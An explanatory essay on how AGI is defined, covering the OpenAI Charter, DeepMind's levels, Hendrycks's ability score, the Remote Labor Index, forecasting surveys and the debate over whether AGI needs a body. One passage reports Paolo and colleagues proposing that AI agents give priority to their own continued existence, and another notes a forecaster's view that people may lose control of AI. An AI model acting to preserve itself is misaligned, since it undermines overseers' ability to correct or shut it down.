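OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify whether manual work counts, but plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so on a plain reading they do. Morris and colleagues suggest in a footnote that OpenAI didn't mean to include manual work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, when the division was still open. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't mention work, and a system could meet it without being able to do manual tasks.

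"Most" is also ambiguous, because there are several ways to measure work. Suppose desk work takes up 40% of the hours people work in some country but earns 60% of the wages. An AI that outperformed people at all desk work and nothing else would be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours. Since these shares differ between countries, the same system might qualify in Luxembourg and not in Malawi. It might also stop qualifying under the wage measure if it made desk work so cheap that the work's share of wages fell below half.

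Morris and colleagues also object that a system able to do a job might produce no economic value because laws or customers prevent its use. They would rather define AGI by what a system can do.

### The remote worker

Comparing AI with a remote worker avoids the question of whether AGI must be able to do physical work such as plumbing. By this standard, an AI is AGI if it can do any job that a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. This is still demanding, because remote workers stay in a job for months, remember what their colleagues told them, and learn the parts of the job that nobody wrote down.

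The remote-worker standard doesn't clearly exclude all physical work. People can steer robots from a distance, and someone who does this from home for a living is a remote worker. If that job counts, an AI has to be able to control a robot to meet the standard. Most people who use the standard probably aren't thinking of teleoperators, and they could exclude them by adding a few words to the definition.

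### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with a grid. Its columns are for generality, which is either narrow or general, and its rows are for performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
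| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

From the Competent level up, a system is compared only with people who have the skill in question, so one that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system has to reach its level on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, because it wrote short essays competently but did worse at most other tasks. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

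"General" in this grid means a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks because most existing definitions do so and because AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. The lag is a poor reason, since someone who thinks general intelligence includes physical skill would take it as evidence that AGI is further off. Morris and colleagues treat embodiment more convincingly. They accept that a system may need a body to acquire some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks require. A body would then be part of a route to AGI without having to be part of the definition.

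Morris and colleagues also think that physical skill makes a system more general, but their grid doesn't record it. A model that can do only desk work and one that can also lay bricks would go in the same box. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the grid for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues don't provide a test either. They expect that a system would need to pass a very high percentage of tasks, probably less than 100%, but leave others to choose the tasks and the percentage.

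### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and proposes tests to measure this. The tests cover ten broad abilities derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system is AGI if it scores 100%.

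| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

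The total is easy to misread as a percentage of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Both models are well out of date, so their totals don't show how a 2026 model would do.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to test how well a system thinks, not how good its motors and sensors are. The psychological theory they draw on would have allowed them to include both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in a standard account of the theory, including touch and psychomotor ability, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. Their tests still require some understanding of movement. In one sample question,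 the AI has to choose the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, but it doesn't have to close the suitcase itself.

A different choice of weights gives a very different result. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability as much weight as all the cognitive abilities together:

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

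A system with perfect cognitive scores and no control of a body gets 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the same system 100% if it had perfect scores on their ten abilities. No experiment could show which set of weights is correct, because the two scores measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that in definitions of this kind, the theory fixes the list of human abilities, but whoever adapts the tests to machines still decides how to weight the abilities and combine the scores.

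Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, count motor control as a cognitive ability. They define it as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, and place it under "generation", the ability to produce outputs, which is one of their ten cognitive faculties. Three of them, including Legg, had also worked on the grid that leaves physical tasks out. Burnell and colleagues don't settle how much weight motor control should have within generation, so a system that writes and speaks well but can't move an arm might still do well on that faculty.

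### An AI that can do every desk job

Suppose an AI can do every desk job as well as the top tenth of people in that job, but cannot operate a robot. The table shows how it would be classified under five definitions of AGI.

| Definition | Tasks that count | Level required | Is it AGI? | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Ordinary adult | No | It must handle objects |
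| OpenAI Charter | Economically valuable work | Better than humans at most of it | Unclear | "Most", and whether manual work counts |
| Remote worker | Any job a person can do from home | Capable employee | Yes, unless teleoperation counts | Only remote jobs count |
| Morris and colleagues | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Five levels | Yes, Expert AGI | "Non-physical" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Probably | No test of motor skill |

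The answer for Hendrycks and colleagues is only "probably" because they test abilities rather than job performance. An AI might do a job well by keeping extensive notes and still score zero for long-term memory storage. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as evidence of general ability.

Under the Charter, the required level of performance could also decide whether the AI in the example counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's definition best fits their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, and this AI reaches only the 90th. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a stricter definition, under which an AI must perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. This AI would fail that definition whether or not physical work counted.

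Two people who accept this description of the AI and disagree only about whether to call it AGI are having a verbal dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues help to avoid it by giving a separate name, "Replacement AI", to a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Whether the AI could soon operate a robot is a factual question, whatever the system is called. "Every desk job" includes writing control software for robots, so the AI might soon be able to write what it needs to operate one, or it might first need years of data from real robots.

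### What the Remote Labor Index measures

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a test that comes close to the remote-worker standard. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work passes.

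In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rise is much harder to dismiss than a rise on exam questions, because people had paid for this kind of work.

A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, or even of remote jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, such as local photography, so being able to cook, clean and lay bricks would not raise a robot's score. They also left out much remote work: projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, those that need a team, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They acknowledge that an AI that scored 100% might still do worse than people at the work they left out.

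The automation rate also counts a cheap logo and an expensive building design equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. Anyone using the index to decide whether AI can do "most" remote work has to choose between the share of projects and the share of their total value, as with the Charter.

In another respect the index is more demanding than a definition based on one person, because it tests the combined skills of many specialists. Hardly any freelancer could animate a film, design a house and mix a song to a professional standard, so an individual would probably score well below 100%. GPT-5's score of 57% on the test of a well-educated adult's abilities is therefore compatible with its score of only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

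### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue, which OpenAI was to pay until it achieved AGI. Under an October 2025 amendment, a panel of independent experts would have had to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

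Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. Such a test would also make physical work irrelevant. An AI that does every desk job would pass if it sold well enough, while an identical one given away for free might never pass. The test has some appeal for a contract, because profit is easier to verify than intelligence.

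In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the AGI condition. Under the terms that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is now non-exclusive. Willison takes the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, as do Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. In effect, the companies applied the elimination test to their own contract by replacing a term they might have disputed with fixed dates and a payment cap.

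heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also put less emphasis on AGI than the company's Charter did.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", except in statutory documents. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

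The order uses the term much more broadly. Its definition covers whatever counts as AI under an existing statute, including any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Spam filters and the software in robot vacuum cleaners therefore count as Super Intelligence. The order changes what agencies call the technology but not the legal definition (Arnold & Porter, a law firm, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*). The definition could still change, because the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

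Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that calls a project the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term. The most serious risk of confusion is in proposals about what researchers call superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, but in the executive branch's new vocabulary that term also covers ordinary AI such as spam filters.

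## Forecasts of AGI under different definitions

If two definitions of AGI apply to different systems, people should expect those systems at different times. Researchers can check this using forecasting sites and surveys, where many people read a written definition and estimate when it will be met.

### A chat test and a model car

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one, has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* sets requirements that an AI could meet entirely on a computer. The AI would have to pass a Turing test, in which it convinces judges that they are talking to a person. It would also have to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett,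 2020) sets harder requirements, including the ability to assemble a model car "when equipped with appropriate actuators".

The phrase about actuators means that the AI doesn't need a body of its own. A model running in a distant data center would meet the clause if it could build the car using a pair of robot arms supplied by someone else.

On October 26, 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the weakly general system and November 8, 2030 for the general one. By early December, the Metaculus median for the general system was April 15, 2030. The table gives the gap between the two medians at three points in time.

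| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | About 3 years 4 months |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | About 6 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | About 3 years 2 months |

The gap nearly doubled during 2025 and then shrank, mainly because the forecast date for the general system moved. Progress in controlling robots during 2026 may have brought that date forward, but readers can't tell from a median date which criterion the forecasters had in mind.

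It would be a mistake to credit the model car with the whole gap, because the questions differ in several other ways:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | The kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Two hours, with judges trying to expose the AI, using text, images and audio |
| Other tests on a computer | SAT mathematics and an Atari game | Broad knowledge and programming |
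| Physical test | None | Assembling a model car |
| Human comparison | A typical college-educated person could easily do everything | At least some people could do everything |

The titles also differ, and someone who skips the criteria would probably give an earlier date for the question with "weakly" in its title. To isolate the effect of the car requirement, a site would need a third question identical to Barnett's but without that requirement.

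For the question that doesn't require a robot, the AI's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than that, so it could fail to qualify however good it is at mathematics. This may help to explain why, in October 2026, the middle half of the combined forecast began on September 23, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already qualified, or they may not have updated their answers.

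Forecasts can give different dates even when they use identical criteria. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised* that copies the terms of Barnett's question. At one point it showed an expected date in 2036. That figure is an average, so a small chance of very late dates makes it later, whereas Metaculus reports a median.

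The two Metaculus questions describe different achievements, so forecasters can give them different dates without contradicting themselves. To find out whether wording alone changes people's answers, we need two questions about the same, or nearly the same, achievement.

### Every task and every occupation

A 2023 survey nearly provided such a pair. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people they reached, and randomly assigned respondents to different questions.

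One group, with 1,714 usable answers, forecast "high-level machine intelligence". The survey defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group, with 774 answers, forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service in which being human is an advantage in itself.

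The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. Both 50% dates come from the same survey, but if two newspapers each reported only one of them, they would appear to be quoting experts who disagreed.

The order of these dates is strange because the earlier milestone seems to imply the later one. An electrician's job consists of tasks, such as reading a plan, drilling through a joist and calming an anxious customer. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all of those, and the same goes for any other occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, and for any year *t* a consistent forecaster should hold that

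P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by *t*)

The survey's combined forecasts break this rule, since the right-hand side reaches 50% in 2047 and the left-hand side takes another 69 years.

The two dates came from different people, so they don't show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But the researchers were assigned to the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that those with late dates just happened to land in the same group. If all the researchers had held a settled view and both questions had elicited it accurately, the dates for full automation would have been no later than the other dates. Many would presumably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions without noticing the connection.

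*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first wave of the survey, had also found full automation much further off, with a 50% chance only after 122 years.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

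### Possible explanations for the 69 years

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable. Someone who thinks of tasks as short, self-contained pieces of work might believe that machines could do every task but still not hold a job for a year, which also requires planning and remembering events from months earlier.

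They also suggest that people think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. The gap would then be a disagreement over whether the machines need bodies, much like the one over the coffee test. The survey contains some evidence against this. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Management and the arts came next. If physical jobs such as plumbing and roofing were the main reason for the late dates, respondents should have named them more often. However, AI researchers may overestimate how hard jobs like their own are to automate.

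Naming a last occupation may itself have affected the forecasts. The respondents who did so had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, so they had particular difficult jobs in mind, while the other group went straight to "every task". Only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Because the two blocks of questions differed in more than their definitions, we can't say how much of the 69-year gap comes from the words "task" and "occupation".

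The method of combining answers can also stretch the gap. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them. They then averaged the curves:

F(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)) / *n*

Here Fᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the milestone arriving by year *t*, and the published date is the year when F(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose four people in ten think full automation has almost no chance this century. The other six must then average about 83% for the combined figure to reach 50%, because 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5. A sizable minority of strong doubters can therefore make the published date decades later, even if most respondents gave dates much closer to those for high-level machine intelligence. Averaging can magnify a difference between the groups' answers, but it can't create one.

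A cleaner comparison in the same survey kept the definition of high-level machine intelligence the same and varied only the form of the question. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example the year by which they would give the milestone a 50% chance. The rest received fixed dates, such as ten or twenty years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied probabilities. Part of the apparent disagreement over AGI dates therefore comes from how the question is asked, and would remain even if everyone agreed on what AGI means.

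### A 2026 panel that left out physical work

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as the human labor. The institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

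The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The experts' median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. The superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Summarizing these forecasts as "AGI by 2050" is misleading, because multiplying the 80% chance of agreement by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, gives only a 40% chance by that date. On the experts' figures, the overall chance would reach 50% sometime in the late 2050s. The panel was also forecasting its own agreement, which could come later than the technology.

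Physical work does not appear to be the main thing separating early forecasts from late ones. The experts' definition leaves it out, yet their date of 2050 is about twenty years later than the Metaculus date for a system that can build a model car. It is even further from the date for the weakly general system, which doesn't need to handle objects either. Much of the difference is probably because the panel's standard, beating the top tenth of professionals in every desk occupation, is far more demanding than an SAT paper and a video game. But the people answering also differed, and the panel answered months before the AI results in mathematics that changed some forecasters' minds in the fall.

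### Separate milestones

One of those forecasters, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away.

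Patel's argument depends on separating the milestones. In it, automated AI research comes first and then speeds up everything else, so a reader can accept the date for AI research but reject the inference to every field. A forecast with a single date for AGI would not allow that distinction. The label for the later milestone leaves some doubt about whether AI would need a body, because a surgeon's expertise is partly manual. If "every field" includes surgery, the 2030 date requires very good robots.

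Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind, and it shows that guesses about which milestones will be hard can be wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new house and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in about three years.

Two weeks after the essay, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published a conversation between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They too attached dates to particular events:

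| Event | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Around 20% | Over 50% |
| Full automation of AI research | — | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Full automation | Median of 2040 | — |
| AI controlling robots to fold laundry and do similar chores at roughly human speed | By 2027 | — |

Erdil thus expects AI to use robots for simple chores about thirteen years before full automation. Anyone who asked only when "AI that can do physical work" will arrive might get either date. "Full automation" could itself mean automating all research, all jobs, or all jobs except manual ones.

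The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo passes the elimination test because it remains when the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" are removed. They disagree about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power could make about ten years of AI progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, slightly below the figure in Patel's summary.

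People's accuracy in forecasting the next year of AI progress may not show whose long-term forecasts are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as people who expected it later.

The surveys also don't show how often people in a debate like this one misunderstand each other. Someone filling in a questionnaire alone can't ask what "every task" covers, as they could in a conversation. Patel opened by saying Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Within five minutes Kokotajlo had corrected this to the claim that people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. The 69-year gap between two groups who never spoke to each other is good evidence that how a question is put can change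 a forecast, but it doesn't show how much misunderstanding would remain after a few minutes of talk. Misunderstanding is probably more likely when someone repeats a date without its definition, because the reader has nobody to ask.

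## The dispute over whether AGI needs a body

Physical skill is implicitly part of AGI in a forecasting question that requires an AI to assemble a model car, but not in a survey that leaves out manual work. Other people have argued directly about whether AGI needs a body, but that claim can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### An argument from 2022

One argument for a body, from 2022, is unusually open about how much depends on the definition. In outline, it goes:

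1. Whether AGI needs a body depends on what AGI means.
2. AGI means an AI that is as good as or better than a human in every respect.
3. Humans do useful physical work, for example in construction, farming and mining.
4. An AI that exists only on computers can't do that work.
5. Therefore an AI that exists only on computers is not AGI.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 3, and step 4 is close to a tautology. The conclusion comes mainly from step 2, which the author simply chose as a baseline. The author grants that a digital AI might run a laboratory, invent breakthrough technologies and write magnificent prose, but still denies that it would be AGI. If we replace step 2 with the remote-worker standard, the same AI qualifies.

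The author's best reason for such a broad definition is a comparison with chess. In the 1990s people considered chess the pinnacle of human intelligence, but nobody now thinks a chess program is generally intelligent. Perhaps desk work will look just as narrow in hindsight. This is a reason to define the term "AGI" broadly, and someone could accept it without changing their mind about what any machine can do.

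The author also considers two cases in between. In one, every cook in the world has an AI that sees and hears the kitchen and tells the cook what to do, moment by moment. The author asks whether this is AGI, and whether an AI that acts through a cook's hands has a body. Ma and Narayanan use a similar arrangement to argue that intelligence doesn't need a body. Their imaginary agent works on the internet, earns money by selling code, and asks a cooperative person to do what it can't, such as getting past a website's checks for bots. The person only follows instructions, and every idea has to come from the agent.

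Ma and Narayanan treat the person as a helper outside the system, while the cook might be part of it. Everyone agrees about who is holding the knife, so this part of the dispute is only about words, as it was for a humanoid run from a distant data center. The remaining question is whether the food would be good. An AI can tell a cook when to turn a steak, but it is hard to describe how firm a dough should feel. A restaurant could test how much that matters.

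The other case is a model trained on data from bodies. In the strongest version of the opposing view, as the author describes it, an AI learns from text and images, never collects data from robots, and can still operate any robot at least as well as a person steering it. The author doubts that this would work without recordings of bodies in action. The author would call the resulting AI embodied if the recordings came from robots but not if they showed people, and admits that this distinction is purely subjective. Two models that control the same robot arm equally well could be classified differently because one was trained on recordings of people and the other on recordings of robots.

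The description of the opposing view is more useful than the line because people can test it. GPT-6.2 Astra partly fit that description when it controlled a real two-armed robot, though it failed more often than it succeeded and may have seen recordings of robots in training.

### Four claims

Three later papers defend embodiment at more length. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that an AI needs a body both to become generally intelligent and to convince people that it has. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, argue that true understanding comes only from living in a world and learning by interacting with it. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues against trying to build AGI by joining together models of text, images and actions. Between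 them and the 2022 argument, there are four separate claims:

| Claim | Who makes it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Doing physical tasks needs a body | The 2022 argument, Tan and Jaiswal, The Gradient | The meaning of the words |
| Learning to be generally intelligent needs a body | The 2022 argument, Tan and Jaiswal, Paolo and colleagues, The Gradient | What systems without bodies can learn |
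| Convincing people that a system is AGI needs a body | Tan and Jaiswal | What persuades people |
| An AI without a body would have a limited economic effect | The 2022 argument | How production works |

The claim about physical tasks is true more or less by definition, since carrying a sofa upstairs requires something physical that can carry it. But this doesn't show that the AI must have a body of its own or have developed in one. Spiegel requires any true AGI to solve problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. This requirement, like step 2 of the 2022 argument, is a choice about how to define AGI.

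Tan and Jaiswal call this the clearest argument for a body but perhaps the least interesting. They consider the objection that moving around and handling things is robotics, not AGI, and answer that one could exclude vision and language in the same way, until "AGI" meant only abstract reasoning. This is a fair complaint, but it is still about what the word means. They also make a factual point, that even an abstract planner can't find a feasible route without knowing such things as the headroom and how much weight the floor will bear. But architects get both from drawings, so the planner's need for this information doesn't settle whether it needs a body to get it.

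### What counts as a body for learning

Whether an AI needs a body to learn general intelligence is mostly a factual question, but the two sides don't mean the same thing by "body". Paolo and colleagues count anything as embodied if it can perceive, interact with, learn from, adapt to and influence its environment, which they say may be digital. One of their examples is a router that learns to manage traffic on a telephone network. They also think the systems that choose posts for people's social media feeds are closer to being embodied than language models are, because the feed systems learn almost entirely from how users react.

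Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and argue that intelligence doesn't require it. They do think intelligence requires grounding, by which they mean that an agent's symbols get their meaning from something outside the symbols. On their account, intelligence consists of four abilities, and only prediction is possible without grounding. The other three are having goals, understanding causes and learning from experience, and they require an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does. That environment could be a computer file system or the internet.

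Much of the disagreement between Paolo and colleagues' *A Call for Embodied AI* and Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* is over the word "embodied". Both papers hold that a system trained once on a fixed set of text falls short, and that an intelligent agent has to act, see what happens and learn from it, possibly without ever touching anything. They probably do still disagree about survival. Paolo and colleagues want agents to give priority to their own continued existence, and think that this would teach them to value the truth. Ma and Narayanan think staying alive is just one difficult long-term goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could take its place.

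The same ambiguity affects the best-known experiment in this literature. Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 study in which one kitten could control a carousel while another could only watch. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. This is good evidence that acting matters for learning to see, at least in cats, but not that having a body matters, since both kittens had one.

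Advocates of embodiment also point out that every agent generally agreed to be intelligent has had a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* gives this as a reason for its hypothesis that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. But people are the only clear example of general intelligence, and they share many other traits, such as having a liver, that general intelligence may not require. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, recommends asking of each proposed requirement whether every general intelligence would need it or humans just happen to have it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly argues that intelligence in general shouldn't be tied to a particular kind of body, though it accepts that we can't understand human intelligence without the body.

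*NeuroAI and Beyond* also suggests that embodiment may separate "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, from the "actual" kind. If the two kinds would succeed and fail at the same tasks, it's hard to see what evidence could tell them apart. If not, it would be clearer to name the tasks on which the simulated kind will fail.

### Mathematics as evidence

AI without a robot body produced striking mathematical results in 2026. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The agents found it without the physical experience of water that a human mathematician may draw on.

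An AI therefore doesn't need a body to do original intellectual work of the highest kind, but most of the writers here didn't think it did. Tan and Jaiswal accept that AI can match people at particular intellectual abilities without a body. They deny that general ability can emerge that way, and even a brilliant proof shows ability at only one kind of task.

The range of tasks that general-purpose models can do is better evidence against the claim that general intelligence must be learned through a body. These models can now do many kinds of freelance work and also control robots, though no one trained them in a body from the start. But they could still hardly load a simulated dishwasher. The claim therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023, particularly for desk work, but it may still hold for skilled handling of objects.

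Spiegel's essay in The Gradient conjectures that language models have memorized very abstract rules for arranging symbols and haven't learned how the world works. A person rejects "the fridge is in the apple" because fridges are bigger than apples, but a model could reject it by using a grammatical category for things that fit inside fridges. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every case. Spiegel's evidence includes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to keep track of the board but relied partly on rules of thumb that don't hold in every game.

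Spiegel also wrote that models become more limited as tasks get more complex and stray further from the training data. The proofs count heavily against taking this as a lasting limit, because the solution to an open problem isn't in anybody's training data. They don't affect the main argument, because people can do mathematics, like Othello, with pen and paper, and Spiegel contrasts such problems with sweeping a floor or driving a car. The robot results matter more to that argument. Spiegel thought the multimodal approach was sure to fail in the near term at things like sensorimotor reasoning and planning movements, but a year later Astra tied a knot in a real rope. That isn't human-level skill, but it's more than Spiegel's prediction suggested.

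The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took a middle position long before large language models existed. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) held that an AI doesn't need a body in theory, but that a body makes teaching it so much easier that trying to do without one would be "a foolish thing". He wanted an AI with a body that also learned from conversation and databases, and he thought teaching it by conversation alone would be painfully slow.

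One of Goertzel's examples shows why. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, Ben no longer has it, but if Ben gives Izabela a cold, he may well still have it. People know countless facts like this without putting them into words. The internet contains most of them implicitly, but Goertzel thought a program would need common sense to understand the text and would have to understand the text to get common sense. Language models escaped this circle by learning both at once from enormous amounts of text, and they handle the example of Ben's cold easily. In reply to the 2022 argument, a reader said that language models had already come much further and faster than advocates of embodiment expected, though the reader thought the question was still open. The reader's point also applies to Goertzel's practical advice, if not to his theory.

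Some failures do suggest that AI is missing something. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, describes a paper in *Neuron* by Akila Kadambi and colleagues. People easily recognize a cluster of moving dots as a person walking, while AI systems may take the dots for a constellation. Kadambi's explanation is that AI doesn't experience the world, but the models may instead have seen very few clips of this kind. Researchers could test this by training a model without a body on many such clips and then showing it new ones. If it recognized the walkers, the task wouldn't require a body. Kadambi's team wants AI to simulate how internal states regulate human behavior, and doesn't ask for a copy of human biology. Software might be able to run such a simulation.

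### Text written by people with bodies

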